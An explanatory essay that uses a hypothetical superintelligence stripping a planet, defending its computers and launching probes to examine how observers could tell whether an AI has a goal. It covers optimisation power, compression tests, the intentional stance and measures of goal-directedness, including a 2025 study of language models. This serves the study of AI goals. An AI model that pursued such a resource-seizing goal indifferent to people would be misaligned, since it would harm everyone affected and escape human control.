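# Whether a superintelligent AI that reshapes a planet has a goal, and how observers could infer it

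## What does it mean to ask whether such a machine has a goal?

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task, including planning. Writers on artificial intelligence usually explain what such a machine would do by naming its goal, as we might explain a neighbour's trip to the shop by saying that she wants milk. But this way of speaking may not fit a machine, and even if it does, an outsider may not be able to work out the goal from what the machine does. Philosophy of mind, decision theory and computer science can all help with these questions, and one example makes their contributions easier to compare.

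Suppose that a superintelligence is at work on a planet while observers watch from a safe distance. They do not know who built it or what for. They see five stages:

1. The machine digs mines and builds factories.
2. It covers much of the surface with energy collectors.
3. It builds computers in huge numbers, and defences around them.
4. It launches probes to other worlds.
5. It turns out large quantities of a product that serves no further use that anyone can see. The product just piles up.

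Anyone who says that the machine's goal is to make its product is answering three questions at once. The first is whether the machine is an optimiser, meaning a system that steers its surroundings towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. The second is whether it has a goal in any stronger sense, which depends partly on whether goals are facts about a system or only a handy way of describing it. The third is which goal it has. Observers might be quite sure that the machine is steering the planet towards some outcome without knowing which one.

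Some authors treat the first two questions as one. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong uses an informal definition on which an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. He admits that deciding what counts as a goal-based agent is "very tricky". For example, if a machine reshaping a planet built factories from every starting position, the definition would count the factories as a goal as well as the product they make, though few people would call the factories its purpose.

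### The vocabulary of goals

A goal is whatever a system selects its actions to bring about. On the planet, it is whatever the digging, building and launching are meant to achieve. Decision theorists divide goals into two types. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, as people pursue fun, and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates instrumental goals with plastic, which people manufacture because it is useful and hardly anyone loves making for its own sake.

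The factories of the first stage are very probably instrumental. Observers can't identify the terminal goal from the factories alone, because almost any goal would require them (a thesis known as instrumental convergence). The product of the fifth stage may be the terminal goal, but it may also be waste from a vast calculation run on the computers of the third stage, in which case the calculation was the goal.

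A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The machine's utility function might be the number of tonnes of product in existence. It would then prefer a planet with ten billion tonnes to one with nine billion, regardless of how much forest each had. If its utility function were instead the number of calculations completed, it might still dig exactly the same mines.

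A utility function ranks outcomes, while a policy is the rule for what an agent does in each situation. For example, the machine's policy might include opening the nearest untouched deposit when a mine runs out of ore, and destroying any rock that drifts towards a collector. The observers see the policy at work only in the situations that happen to arise, and they never see the utility function.

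Two more terms come from mathematical models of sequential choice, in which an agent moves step by step from one state of the world to the next. The reward is the number that the model credits to a state or step for its own sake. It is an entry in a ledger and implies no feeling of pleasure. Any measurable goal, as Armstrong points out, can be turned into rewards by paying the agent for reaching the states that the goal favours and withholding payment otherwise. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. In symbols,

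V(s) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward in the state s itself, the later terms are the rewards at later steps if the agent follows its policy, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen.

Reward and value can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the machine earns one point of reward for each tonne of product. On the day it finishes its factories it has produced nothing, so its reward is zero. If the factories will turn out a million tonnes a year for a thousand years, the value of that day's state is a billion. If the machine could produce only a thousand tonnes a year without factories, the value of the planet without them would be a million over the same period, and the reward that day would again be zero. The machine therefore has a strong reason to build factories, even though the factories themselves earn no reward. They are valuable only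 as a means to the product. This makes it harder for observers to infer the machine's goal, because the effort they see it put into something is a guide to value and may have no connection with reward.

### Three ways to predict a machine

An observer can try to predict what the machine will do next without first settling what a goal is. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances, using a chess-playing computer as his example.

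The physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, a physicist could trace the electrical energy through a chess computer until it printed a move. Dennett thought this would be pointless for chess, but people use the physical stance to predict breakdowns. Anyone can predict that the computer will stop playing if it is flooded.

Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a computer is made of and assumes that each part works as designed. If they know the program, they can predict the computer's next move by following the instructions by hand, and they will be right unless something breaks.

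An opponent who takes the intentional stance treats the chess computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asks which move would be best for a player that aims at checkmate, knows where the pieces stand and has to obey the rules. Dennett judged in 1971 that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human opponent. This method seldom identifies a single move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) observed that perhaps only half a dozen of the very many legal moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them, and the intentional stance narrows the list to those.

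The observers of the planet could use all three stances. From the physical stance, they could predict how much heat the energy collectors will shed, or that a factory will stop when lava reaches it, but they could not follow the whole machine that way. The design stance would let them predict more. Once they recognise a structure as a smelter, they can predict that ore will go in and metal will come out, without knowing what the metal is for. They could work out what the power lines, probe engines and every other part do in the same way, and still not know the purpose of the whole machine.

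The intentional stance can help observers predict what the machine will achieve, even when they can't predict how. Suppose the machine aims to make as much of a product as it can and has found rich ore under an ocean. Observers should then expect the ore to be gone soon. They can't tell whether the machine will drain the ocean or tunnel beneath it, and a superintelligence may well find a method no one has thought of. The prediction is still useful, and reaching it from the physical or design stance would take more work.

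The difficulty is that this stance needs a goal to start from. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires the system ought to have. For people, these include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. He also considered a case close to the present one. Travellers reach a distant planet inhabited by things that move about, multiply, decay and react to events, but otherwise resemble nothing human. He thought the travellers could still ascribe beliefs and desires to these creatures if they had reason to think natural selection had been at work. Selection leaves behind populations whose responses to common events mostly help them survive and propagate, so the travellers can identify what threatens and sustains the creatures and infer from those needs what they want.

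A superintelligence that somebody built may not have an evolutionary history. Observers can still use the regularities in its behaviour and reasonably assume that it is competent, but they can't infer that it wants what living things need from the fact that it is well adapted.

A proposed goal has to let observers predict something they did not build into it, so they cannot simply read the goal off what the machine has just done. Dennett gives the example of claiming that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that it would. Saying after the fifth stage that the machine wanted exactly those five stages, in that order, explains about as little.

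### Why human purposes are a poor guess

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard argument against assuming that a machine that did not evolve would want what an extremely clever person would want with a planet. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal ("final" is his word for terminal). The name comes from geometry, where a position on one of two axes at right angles leaves the position on the other open. He allowed that an evolved alien would probably have some motives to do with food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

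Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He does not include wisdom or good judgement about what is worth wanting. To show that the two can separate, he borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would schedule agony for next Tuesday to escape a mild ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires. Bostrom treats moral truth in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

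Armstrong argues more mechanically that if engineers build a machine around an explicit utility function, they can replace that function and leave the planning machinery unchanged. Many designs, including neural networks, have no such separate component, and for these he shifts the burden of proof to those who deny the thesis. They must hold that, for some goal, even a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources could not build an efficient system to pursue it. That is a strong claim to make about a goal such as stockpiling a product. Armstrong does concede that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple the agent that held it. He sets such goals aside, and stockpiling a product falls under neither exception.

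The orthogonality thesis concerns which pairings of intelligence and goal are possible. Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that every pairing exists in principle but some are much more natural and likely than others. Observers can therefore use the orthogonality thesis to widen their list of candidate goals, but not to judge how likely each one is.

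The longer list still matters because it rules out the argument that a machine this capable could not be using a planet for something so pointless, and the argument that it must by now have acquired curiosity, benevolence or a taste for contemplation. Bostrom did think that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that valued human welfare, so a humane purpose stays on the list. But the observers would need evidence for it, just as they would for the sand grains.

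The main reply is that some goals may be unstable in a mind that reflects on its goals. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. If so, the range of goals a superintelligence could keep may be narrower than the range it could start with, though the goals that last need not be human ones.

Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers could give it a stable goal of their choosing, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If engineers made it by copying a human brain, it might inherit human motives, although he warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And some means are useful for so many ends that we can predict them without knowing the end. The observers of the planet know nothing about the designers and have no sign that the machine was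 copied from a human brain, so they can use only the third method. It would have led them to expect the mines, the computers and the probes, but not the heap.

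## How could observers tell an optimiser from a process that merely changes a planet?

Living things once changed the Earth about as thoroughly as the machine is changing its planet, but without a purpose. The Conversation's *Billions of years ago, the rise of oxygen in Earth's atmosphere* says that cyanobacteria in shallow seawater released oxygen through photosynthesis, and that it slowly accumulated in air that had lacked it. BioNumbers' *Date of great oxidation event* quotes Olivia Judson's estimate that significant quantities began to build up between 2.45 and 2.32 billion years ago. The encyclopaedia article *Great Oxidation Event* dates the end of the episode to between 2.1 and 2.0 billion years ago. By then oxygen had altered the chemistry of the whole atmosphere and the shallow ocean, and many species had died out.

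Bacteria added oxygen to Earth's air as waste while they lived and divided, and none of them was trying to change it. Observers in orbit might still have taken the change for a project, because it covered the planet, continued in one direction for an immense time and wiped out many of the previous inhabitants. The size of a change is therefore poor evidence of a goal, and even a change caused by living things may have nothing to do with what they need. Observers need a test based on something other than size, and writers on optimisation have proposed several.

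### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring how small a target a process has hit. Observers list the possible outcomes and rank them by what they think the process prefers. They then count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes).

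Optimisation power is measured in bits. If only one in 1,048,576 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one that occurred, the power is 20 bits, because 1,048,576 is 2^20. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

Suppose a planet has twenty valleys, and each can end up paved or bare. That makes 1,048,576 possible outcomes. The machine paves all twenty. If it prefers more paving to less, no other outcome is as good, so it has exerted 20 bits of optimisation power. If it had paved only nineteen, 21 outcomes would have been at least as good (twenty ways to leave one valley bare, and one way to leave none), and its power would have been about 15.6 bits.

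These figures assume that the machine prefers paved valleys. If it cares only about the first three valleys and happened to pave the rest, the same planet scores 3 bits. If it prefers bare ground, every outcome is at least as good as the one it got, and the score is zero. Observers therefore need to choose the ranking of outcomes before they look at the result. If they choose it afterwards, they can give any planet a high score. Even if coin tosses decided which valleys were paved, a ranking with that exact pattern at the top would give a score of 20 bits.

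Yudkowsky himself raised this problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he asked how we know that no mind wanted the random-looking string produced by 30 coin tosses. He answered that observers should use some of their evidence to infer what the mind prefers and some to infer how powerful it is, then check whether the two together predict the rest. The observers of the valleys could form their guess from the first ten and use it to predict the other ten. Coin tosses would get all ten right only once in 1,024 tries.

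Sometimes the ranking is obvious even when the final goal is not. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that can carry very large currents at high temperatures. Anyone can see that this is a superb way to move electricity, whatever the electricity is for. The observers could judge the machine's power lines in the same way and find strong evidence of optimisation without learning anything about the heap.

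They also have to decide how likely each outcome was to begin with. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, but if lava often floods valleys in that region, twenty covered valleys are no surprise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of proposed measures, therefore includes a default distribution, which can represent what we would expect to happen if the agent did nothing. For the early Earth, an oxygen-rich atmosphere is extremely improbable if the default is a random shuffling of atoms, but much less so if the default includes a sea full of cyanobacteria.

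A further problem, raised by a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that an outcome unlikely to arise by chance can still be evidence against an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, and we find an outcome of 10 bits. Chance alone would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimiser would have done far better. Observers therefore need the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcome is with an optimiser than without one. I think this objection is stronger for a superintelligence than for a weaker system. If a superintelligence has had a planet to itself for centuries and its heap is no bigger than one ordinary factory could have made, it was probably not trying to maximise the heap.

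### Convergence despite disturbance

Optimisation power measures a finished result, while Alex Flint looks at how a system gets there. His account is close to the definition of an optimiser used so far, but adds two requirements to Armstrong's informal version: the set of target states must be small compared with the set of starting states, and the system must recover when something disturbs it on the way.

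Those requirements rule out some things that are merely stable. A satellite knocked into a new orbit does not return to the old one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water started there, and the cap will not bring back a drop that gets out.

A ball in a valley passes this test, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and rolls down again if someone pushes it uphill. But a low wall across the slope will stop it for good. A thermostat with a heater can cope with more. It brings a room up to the set temperature from any colder one, and runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. But it will leave the room cold if someone holds a warm cup against the sensor.

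A mould spreading over damp ground also passes this test, because it can start from a single spore almost anywhere and grows back after someone scrapes part of it away. But it may take over a whole valley and never cross a strip of dry rock. The machine would presumably cross the rock or tunnel under it. When a mine runs out, it opens another, and when lava destroys a factory, it builds a new one somewhere safer. The observers may never find a disturbance it can't handle.

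Since all four pass, observers learn little from a pass alone and more from how many kinds of disturbance the system can overcome. Flint also considers how easily a small change inside the system would give it a different target. Turning a dial is enough for a thermostat, and altering a few memory cells might be enough for a robot, but no small change to a ball will make it roll somewhere else. Observers at a safe distance can't make such a change to the machine, but they may see one if its builders return and change its instructions.

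Flint's account has an advantage over optimisation power because observers can watch where the system keeps ending up without first guessing a ranking. But it was not designed for a case in which the whole planet is a single experiment. To see many starting points, observers have to treat each continent or ore field as a separate trial, which works only if the regions differ enough. They also have to adapt the account to goals with no finishing point. A machine whose goal is to make as much product as possible is not heading for a fixed set of states, because a larger heap would always be better. Observers could instead check whether the tonnage keeps rising from every starting point and resumes rising after every setback.

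A more serious worry is that many ordinary processes converge. The temperature of an unevenly heated metal bar evens out along its length, whatever the pattern of heat at the start. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" optimisation. The oxygen of the early Earth may be another example, since cyanobacteria would have gone on releasing more if something had removed a tenth of it. Observers therefore need some way to decide when attributing a goal to a process adds anything to a description of its mechanism.

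### Compression

Yudkowsky proposed a test based on description length. A goal is worth attributing to a system if stating the goal and how capable the system is shortens the full description of what happens, even after counting the length of that statement. He adds in *Measuring Optimization Power* that there must be no better description that avoids goals. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, and so would Dennett's lectern.

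Suppose the machine chooses a digging site 1,000 times, each time from eight possible sites. An observer wants to send home a complete record of the choices in as few bits as possible. If she has no theory of how the machine chooses, she needs three bits for each choice, or 3,000 bits in total.

A colleague then suggests that the machine follows a fixed local rule and digs at the nearest site with ore close to the surface. The rule takes 300 bits to state and correctly predicts 60% of the choices. She can use a code that gives short strings to the choices the rule predicts and longer ones to the rest. The best such code uses −log₂ p bits for a choice with probability p, so each correct prediction takes about 0.74 bits. Each miss takes about 4.13 bits, because seven other sites share the remaining 40% of probability. The 600 hits and 400 misses take about 2,094 bits, or 2,394 with the rule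 included.

Another colleague suggests that the machine's goal is to increase the output of its product, and that it digs wherever this will increase output most. This hypothesis takes 200 bits to state. The observers can work out from it which site a competent miner would choose, and their predictions are right 90% of the time.

| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the 1,000 choices | Total |
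|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Fixed local rule, right 60% of the time | 300 | 2,094 | 2,394 |
| Goal, right 90% of the time | 200 | 750 | 950 |

Here the goal gives a much shorter description than no theory does, but only because the record is long. After 50 choices, the description with no theory would take 150 bits and the one using the goal about 237. The goal gives the shorter description only after about 89 choices. A later discovery could also undo its advantage. If someone found a mechanical rule that took 500 bits to state and was right 95% of the time, the total would fall to about 927 bits, and the observers would have no reason to prefer the goal.

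The same comparison can be put in terms of probability. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treated "agent" and "device" as two competing explanations of a system's behaviour. A device description says directly which output follows each input. An agent description names something the system is trying to maximise and predicts that it will usually choose the best action for that purpose. They gave the two kinds of explanation equal probability at the start and used Bayes' rule to update it:

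P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Some of the paper's informal examples come from Dennett. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give us the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. Another example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

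Orseau and colleagues then tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be explained as a device, which reacted only to its last move and the square ahead, or as an agent, which headed for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The method also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, so a system does not have to be perfectly efficient to look like an agent. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another, and the method favoured the agent explanation only when the researchers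 allowed for changes of goal. Observers of the planet could similarly mistake an agent for a device if they assumed that the machine had kept one goal throughout.

The table needs a row for "no theory" because a method that compares two explanations can strongly favour one even when both are poor. In one test, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. That figure meant only that the device explanation fit slightly better than the agent explanation. On the scale used, where lower is better, the device scored 141.6 and the agent 144.1, while treating the four moves as equally likely would have scored about 138.6.

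A planet is also much harder to analyse than the grid, where there were only four possible goals and the researchers knew them all. If anything can count as a device, the distinction between devices and agents becomes unclear. A device description could be a program that contains a planner and a goal, and it would then predict everything the agent description does while being longer by only a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues discuss limiting this by penalising a description for the computing time it needs as well as for its length. I doubt that the choice between the two descriptions matters much to the observers, since both would include a goal.

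In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) applies compression to the state of the world instead of a record of choices. Wentworth says that to optimise something is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code. For example, a code might have short strings for worlds with a house on a certain plot and long strings for worlds without one. Builders who turn a pile of timber into a house there shorten the world's description in that code.

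The code can represent a utility function. Suppose a valley can hold no product, some product or a lot of product, and the machine's utilities for these outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. We can assign the outcomes probabilities in the proportions 1, 2 and 4, so that each extra unit of utility doubles the probability. The best code for those probabilities uses about 2.81 bits for no product, 1.81 for some and 0.81 for a lot, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Wentworth shows that the same translation works for utility functions in general, although infinite sets of outcomes need extra care. A machine that maximises expected utility is therefore also minimising the expected length of the world's description in some code.

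This helps explain why some goals might leave hardly any trace, though it does not tell the observers which code to use. In a comment on the post, a reader called localdeity imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a random quarter of its possible states and is equally happy with the rest. When the agent gets what it wants, describing the world still takes 99.58 bits. A superintelligence with a goal that easy to satisfy could succeed without leaving a trace that observers could notice. The machine on the planet is doing a great deal of work, so either its goal is harder to satisfy or it is doing that work for some other reason.

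### Replicators, natural selection and new obstacles

The tests can give conflicting results for a swarm of simple self-copying machines. Suppose each machine lands on a rock, uses the material to build a copy of itself, moves to the nearest unused rock and starts again. None of them plans anything or has any information about the planet as a whole. The swarm would still cover the surface from almost any landing site, and it would fill the gap if a meteorite destroyed a large part of it, so it passes Flint's test. It also gets a huge score for optimisation power if observers rank outcomes by the number of copies. But the program is short and predicts nearly every move, so saying that the swarm wants to cover the planet doesn't make prediction any easier. I would call the swarm a limited kind of optimiser, but I would not use its success as evidence of a goal in any richer sense.

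Natural selection has no foresight, but it produces eyes and wings, which nobody can predict by following every mutation. Biologists do much better by asking what would help an organism leave descendants. Yudkowsky therefore counts natural selection as an optimisation process, except when it cycles. One variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and while that continues selection follows no consistent ranking. He also thinks we should measure intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By that standard evolution does very badly, because it takes millions of species and enormous stretches of time to do what engineers manage with far less.

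If the swarm copied itself imperfectly, it would also be subject to natural selection, and it might eventually get past obstacles that its original program could not handle. Its final effects might then look much like those of a planning machine, so observers would have to look at how it got past each obstacle. A planner can work out a solution before it loses anything, whereas selection has to wait for a variant that happens to work, and most of the others fail along the way.

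Flexible responses to new obstacles are better evidence of a goal than steady progress is. They can also make a goal a shorter description of the machine's behaviour than a mechanical rule. Suppose the observers must add 50 bits to their rule for each new kind of obstacle to cover how the machine responded, while the stated goal already predicts the response. After ten new kinds of obstacle, the rule is 500 bits longer and the statement of the goal is the same length.

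The oxygenation of the early Earth is an example of a process that did not respond to an obstacle. According to *Great Oxidation Event*, oxygen began to escape from the oceans about 1.85 billion years ago, but land surfaces absorbed it, and the level in the air hardly changed for the next billion years. It rose again once these and other stores had filled up. Something that was trying to put oxygen into the air, and could plan, would surely have tried to reduce the amount the land absorbed.

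*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes deliberate interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. The observers are too far away to intervene, but natural events on the planet may serve the same purpose. Suppose a volcano fills the sky with dust and the energy collectors lose most of their power. A swarm with a fixed program would keep building collectors in the dark, whereas an optimiser might start drawing heat from underground or move collectors into orbit. If it started while the volcano was only rumbling, natural selection among its parts on this planet would be a poor explanation, because no eruption had yet destroyed the unprepared parts.

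Even this evidence depends on the obstacle being new. A young squirrel buries nuts before its first winter without needing to understand winter, because earlier squirrels that failed to bury nuts left fewer descendants. Similarly, the machine or its ancestors may have dealt with volcanoes on many other planets and stored ready-made responses. The observers don't know its history, so they should give most weight to how it responds to obstacles peculiar to this planet.

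## Is the goal a fact about the machine or only a way of describing it?

Suppose every test favours a goal, and the shortest description anyone can find of the machine is that it is trying to increase its output. Some philosophers would say the observers have discovered its goal. Others would say they have found a good way to predict the machine, and that whether it has a goal depends on what is going on inside it.

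*True Believers* opens with a version of this disagreement. On one view, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether they have a particular virus, an internal fact about which outsiders can only make educated guesses. On the other, it is like asking whether they have style or talent, which depends partly on the questioner's interests. Dennett thought each view was half right. He held that beliefs and desires are objective, but that we can discover them only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well its predictions turn out. On his account, if the stance yields many reliable predictions of something's behaviour, that thing has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense.

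### The pattern the Martians miss

One objection is that this makes a goal depend on the observer's limits. Dennett discussed a version from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so intelligent that they can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They have no more need to talk about human desires than an engineer has to talk about what a thermostat wants. It seems to follow that people have desires from a human point of view but not from a Martian one.

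Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he or many other people could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Someone who knows only the particles can't see what all these ways have in common. Dennett also imagined a contest in which a human and a Martian overhear a woman on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away. Unless he understands desires, he will find the human's success miraculous.

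A good enough physicist could predict the path of every load of ore on the planet, but would not notice that if one pit had flooded, the ore would have come from another. The goal explains what the actual loads have in common with the ones that would have replaced them.

Dennett called this a mild sort of realism. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but they can't choose how well it works. He also accepted that two different attributions might work about equally well, and better than any others, in which case there would be no further fact about which was right. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a starker statement from 1987, in which Dennett summarized what he saw as an emerging consensus that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't do without talking about them.

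The more complicated a system is, the harder it is to find rival interpretations of it. A thermostat's few internal states could just as well be about the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, because the same mechanism could control either. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. He borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated decodings that both make sense. The machine's mines, smelters and probes are like a very long message, so the observers are unlikely to find two unrelated goals that both explain them, though they may find several closely related ones.

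### Every system can have a goal if beliefs are free

If a thing has a goal whenever some goal describes its behaviour well, the concept is useful only if there are things that no goal describes well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) investigated this mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else designed for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows the robot's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that have never come up, and tries to interpret it as a rational agent.

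To attribute a goal to a robot, the theorist invents an environment for it. At each step the environment takes in the robot's action and returns a sensor reading and a signal marking whether that step was a success. The robot receives the reading but not the signal. If no other policy would be more likely to achieve at least one success in this environment, the theorist can consistently say that the robot is pursuing that success. The invented environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the robot supposedly believes about the world as well as what it wants.

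McGregor and colleagues found that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, the theorist could invent an environment in which the robot succeeds whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, including that of a rock. Finding a goal for which a machine's behaviour is optimal is therefore not enough to show that the machine has a goal. Interpretations can still be better or worse, and the trivial one is useless for prediction because it is compatible with anything the robot might do.

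The theorist might therefore insist on an environment in which the robot's policy is the only optimal one. No such environment exists for a system that sometimes acts at random, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. But for any deterministic system, meaning one that always does the same thing after the same history, the theorist can invent an environment in which a single departure from the system's behavior would make success impossible. The machine's "goal" would then be to do exactly what it does in every circumstance. That goal identifies its policy uniquely, but it explains the machine's behavior no better than a desire to stay put explains why Dennett's lectern doesn't move.

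This second result is a problem for anyone hoping to find a feature of behaviour that agents have and mechanisms lack, but it doesn't show that "it wants more product" is as empty as the goal that repeats the whole policy. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank interpretations by how natural or useful they are, and they suspect that a way to rank them would involve limits on an agent's memory and reasoning. The compression test does rank them, because a goal that repeats the whole policy takes as long to state as the policy itself.

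The framework also shows that different goals can explain the same behaviour if observers attribute different beliefs to the machine as well. The machine might be piling up its product because it wants as much as possible, or because it wants to be left alone and believes that somebody will soon come to collect the product as tribute. A superintelligence is unlikely to be badly wrong about its own planet, so if nobody has come for the heap in a thousand years, observers can discount the tribute explanation.

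An interpretation should also be consistent over time. McGregor and colleagues describe earlier work that imposes this condition on a system's internal states, and Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo extended that work from beliefs to rational action. Suppose the observers interpret one internal state of the machine as a 50% belief that there is ore under a ridge. The machine then drills and gets a result that is four times as likely if the ore is there as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the observers now have to interpret its new state as an 80% belief, so they can't assign beliefs to each state as they please. But the condition is fairly weak, and a system that has one interpretation meeting it also has others.

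In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, a system must update its beliefs on its latest sensor reading and also on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. Suppose the machine needs just one probe to reach a certain star. It has launched a probe that had a 90% chance of arriving, and it cannot find out whether the probe did. If the probe arrived, nothing the machine does now matters, so it should plan as though the probe was lost and send another by a safer route. Observers might conclude that the machine believed the first probe was lost, when it thought this only 10% likely.

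### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares how well a proposed goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing would.

A goal alone doesn't predict anything until we know how good the system is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible, so that they assume nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts what the system really does:

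goal-directedness = average of [log₂(probability that the best of these policies gives to the actual choice) − log₂(1 ÷ number of options)], added up over all the choices.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 90% of the time. The best predicting policy also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing gets −1, and the mouse's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, one that did so 80% of the time would score 0.28, and one that chose at random would score zero. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.53, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

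The same scheme applies to the observers' record of 1,000 digging choices. If the seven worse sites were all equally bad, the machine's score would be the 2,250 bits (2.25 per choice) that the goal saved compared with having no theory.

When nobody knows the goal, the measure can search a whole class of possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff, despite gusts of wind. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal fell, because an easier goal makes success less impressive. But the highest score in the class stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked like an agent that cared only about those. Observers of the planet could make the same mistake. If the machine's goal is a heap of any of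 ten metals, and it heaps copper because copper is easiest to get, it will look as if it wants copper specifically.

The score also depends on what the observers choose to measure. Every deterministic system gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions, because such a goal can simply restate its policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about the surroundings, such as the size of the heap. But if the machine's goal concerns something the observers have not thought to measure, such as the calculations inside its computers, its score may be misleadingly low. A high score also does not show that the thing measured is an end rather than a means. If the machine can affect the heap only through its factories' output, and each score allows any preference about what it measures, then factory output will score at least as high as the heap.

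A low score may also mean that a system is bad at something it is trying hard to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing a system with what its own abilities would let it achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

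A machine's equipment might produce one million tonnes a year when run at random and eleven million when used as well as the machine knows how. If the machine produces six million, it scores 0.5. An unskilled machine would still score 1 if it did its best.

Everitt and colleagues applied the definition to eight language models in the spring of 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings varied slightly. The researchers had separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task, and they calculated how tall its towers would have been with that accuracy. Most models built shorter towers than that, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them in the instructions helped only a little. The definition is still useful,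 although those models are now old.

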